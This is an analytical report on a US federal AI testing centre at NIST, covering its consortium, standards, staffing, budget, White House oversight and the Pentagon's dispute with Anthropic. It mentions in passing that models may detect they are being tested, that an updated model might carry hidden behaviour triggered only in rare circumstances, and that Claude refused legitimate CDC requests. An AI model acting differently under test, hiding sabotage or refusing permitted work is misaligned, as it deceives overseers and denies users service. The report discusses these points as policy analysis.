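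Much of NIST's drafting now involves a consortium of outside organisations. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and had over 280 members. NIST (2026) renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in a Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026, revised its research and invited more organisations to apply. The notice describes the consortium's purpose as a new measurement science to "promote the development and use of AI".

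The notice opens membership to any interested organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, and sets no final deadline for applications. Members sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST, and existing members may have to amend theirs. NIST initially announced six task groups, including one to work on the zero draft on testing and a revived group on chemical and biological security, so some safety work continues even though the consortium's name no longer includes "safety".

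The consortium has been secretive. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The new agreement also restricts what members can say in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives them a fixed paragraph for describing the consortium, forbids further statements, and tells members who plan an opinion article to send it to NIST for clearance. An agency has reason to stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, but the rule could also discourage a university or consumer group from telling the public that companies had weakened a draft standard.

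### An international consensus on testing

The centre founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now focuses on the science of evaluation.

In December 2025 the centre hosted members and industry representatives in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. In February 2026 the network published its areas of agreement and open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says this consensus reflects much of the centre's work, including AI 800-2. The fuller guide followed on 24 July, with a contribution from Australia's AI safety institute, according to the Department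 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

Within six months, the centre's draft guidance, which had no legal force, had become the main basis for advice from ten members, including the European Union, whose approach to AI regulation the US administration opposes. This is the best evidence that other institutions use the centre's guidance. Shared methods also save work, because American officials can make more use of a British result when they know how the testers obtained it.

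However, the agreement covers the easier part of the subject. The international guide deals with existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of uplift and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. The members have not settled which steps a tester with little money should prioritise, or how to measure whether a model has detected that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this.

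### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Federal purchasing is the route the administration controls most directly. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, reports that under a March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the centre will help develop guidelines for assessing systems before agencies use them, and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. The agreement is between two agencies and does not itself oblige any company to do anything. If the GSA made a specified form of testing a condition of purchase, developers would have to carry it out in order to sell their models to the GSA.

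NIST can't enforce its cybersecurity guidance, but federal agencies can make it binding by writing it into their contracts. Since the end of 2017 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued for defrauding the government. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defence and space agency contracts.

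Texas and Colorado have passed laws that give NIST's AI framework some legal weight by encouraging companies to use it without requiring them to. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's supplement to the framework on generative AI, or with a similar recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally passed, offered a comparable defence to companies that found and corrected a violation.

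The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the supplement, so if federal officials rewrote the supplement, they would change what a company must do to qualify for the defence, without a vote of the state's legislature. Political revisions to NIST's documents therefore matter more than their voluntary status suggests.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The law does not require developers to follow NIST's guidance, but if a developer writes one of NIST's practices into its framework and then misleads the public about following it, the state can seek a fine.

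European rules could have a similar effect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The international guide notes that the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and AI 800-2 is meant to promote the same qualities. An American developer that follows NIST's guidance might therefore find it easier to satisfy European regulators.

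Insurance has so far done less to give voluntary standards force. In 2023 the association of American state insurance commissioners issued a model bulletin that lets insurers rely on NIST's framework in managing their own use of AI, but this provision doesn't cover what they demand of AI developers. The Box Commons, a small group, argued in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, and asked NIST to plan for this. An insurer would have good reason to ask for such results before covering a company against damage by its AI agents, but the comment is poor evidence that many insurers already do.

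Courts can use a voluntary standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A victim of an AI agent's mistake could point to a NIST practice that the developer had ignored, and a developer could defend itself by showing that it had followed one. Neither argument would settle the case automatically. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, which could have warned their crews of a storm, even though few tugs had radios. An entire industry can be careless, so following a standard that AI companies wrote for themselves might not protect them.

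### Industry's influence and the pace of drafting

Critics of voluntary standards often object that the companies concerned write them. The agent initiative is openly "industry-led", and a large developer can assign several employees to a draft that a civil rights group must fit around its other work. NIST selects qualified consortium members in the order in which they apply, not to balance interests. The companies that signed the White House Accord might also prefer their own minimum standards to any from NIST.

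Supporters reply that developers know how their systems work, and that rules written without their help might be impossible to follow. Anyone can comment on a draft, as the Princeton researchers and the civil rights groups did. The ten principles for agents are also stricter than one would expect if industry had captured the process, since they include protections that current technology does not fully provide. NIST could resolve much of this dispute by publishing the comments on AI 800-2 with the final version, so readers could see whose suggestions it accepted.

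The other common complaint is that standards arrive too late. Lane acknowledges that AI standards often lag behind use of the technology, particularly for generative AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between the draft of AI 800-2 in January and the international guide in July. A list of recommended benchmarks would have become outdated in that time. Most of the advice in AI 800-2 stays useful for longer, because testers should keep the final questions separate and report the margin of error whatever the model. The delay is more serious for agents, because their new abilities create risks that older methods were not designed to find.

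NIST may be adding to the confusion by publishing so many documents. In August 2026 it released another draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital that wants to test a chatbot now has to choose between that method, AI 800-2 and the planned zero draft. The documents have different purposes, but a short guide to choosing among them would probably help the hospital more than another framework.

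It is hard to say how much any of this has changed companies' behaviour. Lane found no shared method for measuring the effects of standards, and proposes comparing organisations affected by a standard with similar ones that are not. For AI 800-2, a simpler first step would be to compare developers' system cards from before and after January 2026. If more of the later cards report margins of error, repeated trials and the exact settings used, the guidance may be having an effect, although developers might have made those changes anyway. It would be stronger evidence if a developer cited the guidance when publishing a less flattering score.

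## Directors, staff, money and the line to the White House

To test frontier models well, the centre needs staff who could earn far more at the companies that build them. It also needs a director who will report a serious flaw even if the company or the White House would rather keep it quiet. It has struggled to keep a director, and had an appointed one for only about three months between February 2025 and November 2026.

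### The succession of leaders

| Leader | In charge | Background | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Economic policy adviser to President Biden | Left 16 days after Trump took office |
| No announced director | February 2025 to April 2026 | – | – |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | The White House removed him |
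| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Senior science posts in government and at the non-profit MITRE | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Engineering dean at Purdue University; director of NIST | Still acting director in November 2026 |

Kelly was a policy official rather than a scientist. According to TIME, she had worked on Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning. Insurance Journal (2025) credits her with the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain.

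The administration seems to have announced no successor for 14 months. Much of NIST also lacked permanent leaders. A June 2025 presentation (NIST, 2025) lists an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and an acting head of the office that coordinates standards, and NIST had an acting director. Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, introduced the centre's work when NIST briefed its outside advisers in March 2026.

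Fall had more experience running government science than anyone else on the list. According to MeriTalk, he directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, which does research for federal agencies. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall had also been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research.

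Accounts of why Fall left differ. On 20 July a Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office at NIST only on 30 June, so he must have begun looking for a replacement almost at once. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" Burns and Fall. But the Wall Street Journal and Transformer articles he cites appeared before Fall left, and elsewhere in the letter he says that Fall resigned. The evidence that somebody forced Fall out is therefore weak, although a temporary appointment would be an odd choice for a centre that had gone more than a year without a director.

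In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The advantage of Raman's double role is that, as a Senate-confirmed under secretary of commerce, he outranks any director the centre could hire. But he also has to run the rest of NIST, and negotiating with five frontier developers could easily take up a director's whole week.

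### The technical staff

Transformer wrote in July that the centre's technical staff are widely regarded as among the best in Washington. The best known is Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety in April 2024 and still held the post when the article appeared. He previously led OpenAI's work on making language models behave as intended, and helped develop the now standard method of training them on people's ratings of their answers. He also founded the research group from which the evaluator METR later split off.

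The Associated Press reported in November that people had left the centre, but it detailed only the two directors' exits. There is no public sign that Christiano has left. The size of the staff is also uncertain. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny", and Transformer says only that UK AISI has more than three times as many people.

If an employee costs about $250,000 a year including benefits, $10 million pays for only 40 people and leaves nothing for computing, travel or outside experts. The centre has many tasks to cover, so it probably relies on a handful of specialists for several of them. Losing two or three people could stop a whole line of testing.

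### Hiring routes

In December 2025 NIST invited AI experts to express interest in working with the centre. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists three ways to do so, through ordinary federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with non-profits. The centre wanted software engineers, AI researchers, hacking and biosecurity specialists, structural biologists and measurement experts. It has offices in Washington and San Francisco.

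Federal law provides several other routes, which differ mainly in who pays and whether the person has to give up another job.

| Route | Terms | Open to someone at an AI company? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal job | Permanent or for a fixed term; standard salaries stop a little below $200,000 | Yes, after resigning |
| Special expert post | Salary up to the vice president's; NIST may fill only 15 | Yes, after resigning |
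| Fellowship | Up to four years | Depends on the programme |
| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Up to two years, renewable for two more; the two employers can share the cost | No; it covers universities, state and local governments and some non-profits |
| Special government employee | Up to 130 days in a year, paid or unpaid | Yes, without resigning, but conflict rules apply |
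| Guest researcher | Works at NIST under an agreement, usually on another employer's payroll | Possible, but awkward for someone who would test competitors' models |

The special posts would help with the pay gap, but the centre can hardly afford them. Fifteen experts at $250,000 each would cost $3.75 million a year before benefits, well over a third of its annual appropriation. Some members of Congress have proposed raising the limit on these posts, which would achieve little without a larger budget.

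A developer cannot top up a former employee's government salary, because a criminal law generally forbids outside pay for federal work. Academics on secondment, however, can keep a university salary while working for the government.

The centre can also get outside expertise through research agreements. NIST's March 2026 briefing lists agreements with METR, the data company Scale AI, the think tank RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities. These agreements give the centre access to private benchmarks and data. The partners help most with building tests, but the centre still needs its own staff to judge a developer's confidential results. In the same briefing, NIST asked its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that its existing hiring routes were not bringing in enough of them.

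Pay may not be the only obstacle to hiring. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluation teams and hiring outside firms. A specialist who wants her findings to matter might reasonably prefer to work for one of those firms.

### Shares, former employers and future jobs

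The main conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars executive branch employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would affect their finances. The bar also applies if the matter would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, or any company with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI in January 2027 with $2 million of its shares and joins the centre. While she holds the shares, she could commit a crime by helping to test an OpenAI model. She might also have to avoid testing Anthropic's latest model if the result would directly and predictably change OpenAI's value.

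She could ask for a waiver, but officials may grant one only if the stake is too small to be likely to affect her work. Selling the shares is more realistic. If ethics officials certify in advance that she has to sell, she can postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Selling may still be difficult if the shares are not publicly traded and the company restricts who can buy them.

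An employee can generally test a Google model while owning up to $15,000 of Google's publicly traded shares, and broad index funds raise no problem. The exemption for small shareholdings covers only publicly traded shares.

Even after the sale, a second rule would restrict the OpenAI researcher's work for a year after she left the company. She should stay out of matters in which OpenAI is a party unless an ethics official decides that the government's need for her outweighs doubts about her impartiality. The period would normally be two years if OpenAI had given her a special payment because she was leaving for the government.

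These rules constrain a small centre more than a large department. Only five developers are under announced agreements, so a specialist who can't work on one of them is unavailable for a large part of the most important testing. Guest researchers, by contrast, are generally not federal employees, so the criminal law may not apply to them, and NIST has to put equivalent protections into their agreements.

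The law is weakest on what officials do after they leave. They may not represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but they may work for a company they tested. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the institute, which had signed a testing agreement with the company. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced her, but employees who hope to move to a developer have a reason not to offend it. They have to recuse themselves from work involving that developer only once they start looking for a job there.

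### For and against hiring from the laboratories

Much of the knowledge needed to test a frontier model exists only inside the companies. Developers publish little about how they train their models, where their safeguards have failed, or which internal tests they consider unreliable. Someone who has worked on these problems knows what to ask for and can tell when a company's answer is incomplete. The centre's attack on ChatGPT Agent required this kind of experience. Developers may also be more willing to discuss a weakness with a former colleague than with an official who would take much longer to understand it.

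The objections concern money, which the law handles fairly well, and loyalty, which it cannot handle. A former employee may have close friends at the company and may share its assumptions about which risks deserve attention. Competitors may worry that she will judge their models by her old employer's standards. Christiano ended his formal tie to Anthropic when he joined the institute, by resigning as a trustee of the body that helps choose the company's board, but a sceptical competitor could still object.

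Ties to a developer can also make an official politically vulnerable, as Burns's removal shows. An administration that distrusts a company may treat anyone who has worked there as its representative, even if that person has sold their shares or signed an ethics agreement.

If the centre refused to hire from the laboratories, it would have to rely on academics, government scientists and people from private evaluators. Many of them are excellent, but few have worked inside a frontier company, and some evaluators have their own ties to the laboratories. Mixed teams seem better. A former OpenAI researcher could help design tests for every model but leave the final judgement on OpenAI's models to colleagues with no connection to the company.

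This works less well for the director, who handles every agreement and has to approve every important finding. If the director has to withdraw from one developer's business for a year, no deputy can entirely fill the gap. Experience at a laboratory is therefore more valuable in the technical staff than in the director, for whom a record of running a scientific agency may count for more.

### What the budget figures mean

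Figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $55 million because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The money that Congress set aside for the centre in 2026 |
| $11.0 million | NIST's starting figure for the centre in its 2027 budget request |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan |
| $28.0 million | What the administration requested for the centre for 2027 |
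| At least $55 million | AI work at NIST as a whole in 2026 |

The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. Transformer describes it as $10 million split over two years. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) describes an award of the same size for evaluation tools, model tests and guidance. This is probably the same money, in which case the centre was still drawing on it two years later.

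Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, argued in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* that safety testing needs steady annual funding, and called the award a "one-time grant". "Loan" is more accurate, because the fund normally expects agencies to repay at least part of what they receive. Once the centre has spent the loan, its income will fall by a third unless Congress replaces the money. Stevens and Representative Jay Obernolte had already asked for an extra $10 million a year, without success.

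The $55 million figure comes from Congress's instructions for NIST's 2026 budget, as summarised by Federal Budget IQ. Most of it pays for work outside the centre, so quoting it as the centre's budget overstates that budget several times over.

The 2027 budget request is the best evidence that the administration wants the centre to grow. In a June 2026 budget presentation, NIST (2026) proposed an additional $17 million for the centre, which would more than double its funding. The same request would cut NIST's total funding for laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or about 14%. In 2024, Congress likewise gave the new institute up to $10 million while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%. The centre relies on the rest of NIST for much of its standards work, and on NIST's Information Technology Laboratory for the agent initiative, so cuts elsewhere at NIST could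 offset some of the benefit of a larger budget.

### The comparison with UK AISI

The Associated Press says that the centre has about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counts only the centre's $10 million appropriation, and Transformer adds half of the loan, for a total of $15 million. Both imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. If Congress granted the full 2027 request, the centre would have about a third as much as UK AISI.

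Transformer's figures also suggest that UK AISI spends up to twice as much per employee as the centre. The extra money could go on higher salaries, computing or outside research. UK AISI also has priority access to government-funded supercomputers, which a comparison of budgets may not capture. Long hacking tests need a lot of computing, so these resources may help explain why UK AISI can let models work for much longer than the centre does.

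The ratios exaggerate the difference between the two governments, because the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories also contribute to American testing and their spending is not in the centre's budget. Britain has its own security agencies, but they are smaller. The centre's budget is still a measure of how much independent expertise the Commerce Department can bring to discussions with the NSA and the laboratories, and by that measure the United States is weak for the country where most frontier developers are based.

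### Who manages the centre

The centre's director formally answers to the director of NIST, who answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In practice, two White House officials have shared control of the centre since about April 2026. They are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, who was then the national cyber director. Lutnick invited them to co-manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official cited by the news site The Information in a report summarised by Reuters.

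Their influence was soon visible in June's halt in publication, as Cairncross was among the officials behind it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the June order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that some officials thought it gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Senator Ted Budd addressed his letter about the halt (*CAISI Letter*, 2026) to Cairncross and Kratsios, and only copied in Lutnick, whose department contains the centre.

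On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It did not name them. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

Four weeks later the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The headline says that staff "are reporting" to the White House, but the article describes only a request and does not name the office. Together the two reports make a change in the reporting line likely, but they do not establish that the three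 officials have moved.

After the November elections, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that banks, airlines and federal agencies had suffered outages after installing fixes for software flaws that AI had found. Democrats had accused the administration of explaining the outages too slowly. A person familiar with the decision said that Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee, whereas Davies had run cybersecurity at large companies, including Unilever.

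Davies may understand the centre's findings on hacking better than her predecessor did. But the change shows the weakness of an arrangement that depends on personal invitation. No published rule covers whether she inherits Cairncross's share in managing the centre, whether his instructions on publication still apply, or what Raman should do if Davies and Kratsios disagree.

### Influence gained and independence lost

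Supporters of closer ties argue that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. The argument has some force, because even a correct finding is useless if the people deciding on a model have already made up their minds when they receive it. Technical staff can be close to the head of government, as in Britain, where Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer considers the institute more influential across the British government than the centre is across the American one.

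The American arrangement has so far produced less influence than its supporters might expect. Kratsios and Cairncross had been sharing control for about two months when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, and Transformer found that the centre played only a peripheral part in that decision. Six months after Lutnick's invitation, the White House was still complaining about coordination. The administration had requested the larger budget months before the October plan, so the plan cannot explain the request.

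White House officials could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry or to suit a policy. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. There is no public evidence that an official has changed any of the centre's results, but officials have stopped it from publishing some of them, which makes any later interference harder to detect. UK AISI's closeness to the prime minister is less troubling because the institute regularly publishes findings that outsiders can check.

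Informal White House control can obscure who made a decision. If a White House official phones the centre's staff and tells them to drop a test, there may be no written order for Congress to request, and Lutnick remains formally responsible for a decision he did not make. An employee who objects has no obvious person to complain to, because the official is not formally her superior. Formally transferring the centre to the White House would at least show who was in charge.

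The government has a better arrangement for its economic statistics. The president's advisers see the monthly jobs figures shortly before the public does but have no part in compiling them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes on a date fixed in advance. The centre could likewise give the White House its findings first, but leave their content to its scientists alone and publish the unclassified part on a fixed schedule. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner in August 2025 after weak jobs figures, so such rules would probably protect the centre's findings better than they would protect its director.

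## The government's dispute with Anthropic and the removal of a director

Collin Burns ran the centre for four days in April 2026. According to anonymous sources, the White House forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic. The company was suing the government at the time, after a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its Claude models. The centre had no known part in that dispute, but it tests Claude, so its work could suffer if Anthropic and the government stopped cooperating.

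### Two limits on military use

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users apply Claude to foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but its terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

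In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

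Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it restricts the supplier's use in government contracts. Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

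A military operation had added to the Pentagon's distrust. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in the operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with military operations. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

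### The order to stop using Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even outside their military work.

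Hegseth signed the formal designation later, on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies had already begun to act against Anthropic. The General Services Administration (GSA) suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for commercial AI, and the Treasury and State departments cut ties with the company. Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. Some offices of the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, removed Anthropic's products. Lin's ruling does not name those offices, so it is unclear whether the centre was one of them.

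The direct loss of government business was small for Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) compares the $200 million agreement with the company's annualised revenue, which rose from $14 billion in February to over $47 billion in May. The ban on contractors threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm.

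### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses force, because they answer to voters for those decisions and Congress can outlaw a use of AI that it finds unacceptable. If every supplier adds its own prohibitions, commanders have to follow different rules for different software. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If that account is accurate, a commander under attack might have to wait for the company's permission.

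The Pentagon also argues that it cannot fully predict what Claude will do. Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests, and nobody can list every refusal in advance. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyers cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

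Anthropic says it was describing the limits of its product. It believes that Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argues that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to. Its restrictions on military users were contractual. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it can't change or switch off a model it has already delivered. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

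The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but not to stop a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude for its accounts. Hegseth also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which weakens his case because he could hardly have thought it too dangerous to use. But Anthropic's point about contractual limits is incomplete, since how Anthropic trains Claude also affects what it will do, and a military customer has reason to care about that.

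Testing could have settled part of the argument. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver an updated model with hidden changes. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new version before the military uses it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record explaining why those tests would be insufficient. Officials could have answered that a saboteur would make the hidden behaviour appear only in rare circumstances, which ordinary tests easily miss.

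The centre's staff know the strengths and weaknesses of such tests better than most people in government. But Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, so Hegseth apparently made the designation without any finding from the centre.

### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results.

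| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation, the ban on contractors and Trump's order to agencies | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation, but sped up the case |
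| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | Civilian agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may use it in other work | The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid its use in Pentagon contracts |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also found that Anthropic was not an adversary under the law.

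In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, both Trump appointees. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that they held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to RedState. The judges also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

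The majority's reading could also apply to other frontier developers, because they too train their models to refuse some requests. The centre counts such refusals in a model's favour when it runs its tests. The two views are compatible, because a refusal can protect the public in one setting and obstruct a soldier in another. But a developer that wants to satisfy both the centre and the Pentagon may have to build separate versions of its model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its version for national security users.

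On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

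Two days later, while a request for the full court to rehear the case was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a court intervenes, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude in December 2026, but civilian agencies are free to use it.

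### Four days in April

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI, and his LinkedIn profile listed him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department chose him to lead the centre in April 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits were under way.

The first account of Burns's removal appeared on 23 April in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce had selected Chris Fall instead of Burns, who was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

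The Washington Post gave a different account, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), in which Burns started work on Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday. The Post's sources, who described private conversations on condition of anonymity, said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, adds that the White House acted after it "realized" where Burns had worked, and that he was asked to resign.

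| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce chose Burns, then replaced him with Fall | Statements from the department | Documented |
| Burns had recently worked at Anthropic | His LinkedIn profile | Documented |
| Burns had started the job | The Post's anonymous sources; the Daily Signal described him as still joining | Likely, since new employees do much of the paperwork in their first days |
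| The White House made the decision | The Post's anonymous sources; Commerce presented the decision as its own | Likely |
| Officials objected to his work at Anthropic | The Post's anonymous sources | Likely, but no official has said so publicly |
| The Pentagon dispute caused the objection | The timing, and the administration's hostility to Anthropic | An inference |

Later articles mostly rely on these reports, so they add little evidence. For example, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes Burns as "reportedly pushed out" without saying by whom.

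In the only official explanation, which was unrelated to Anthropic, a department spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership". Fall had managed large research programmes and Burns apparently had not. That is a sensible reason to prefer Fall, but it doesn't explain why the department chose Burns first and changed its mind in the same week, since both men's careers were easy to check.

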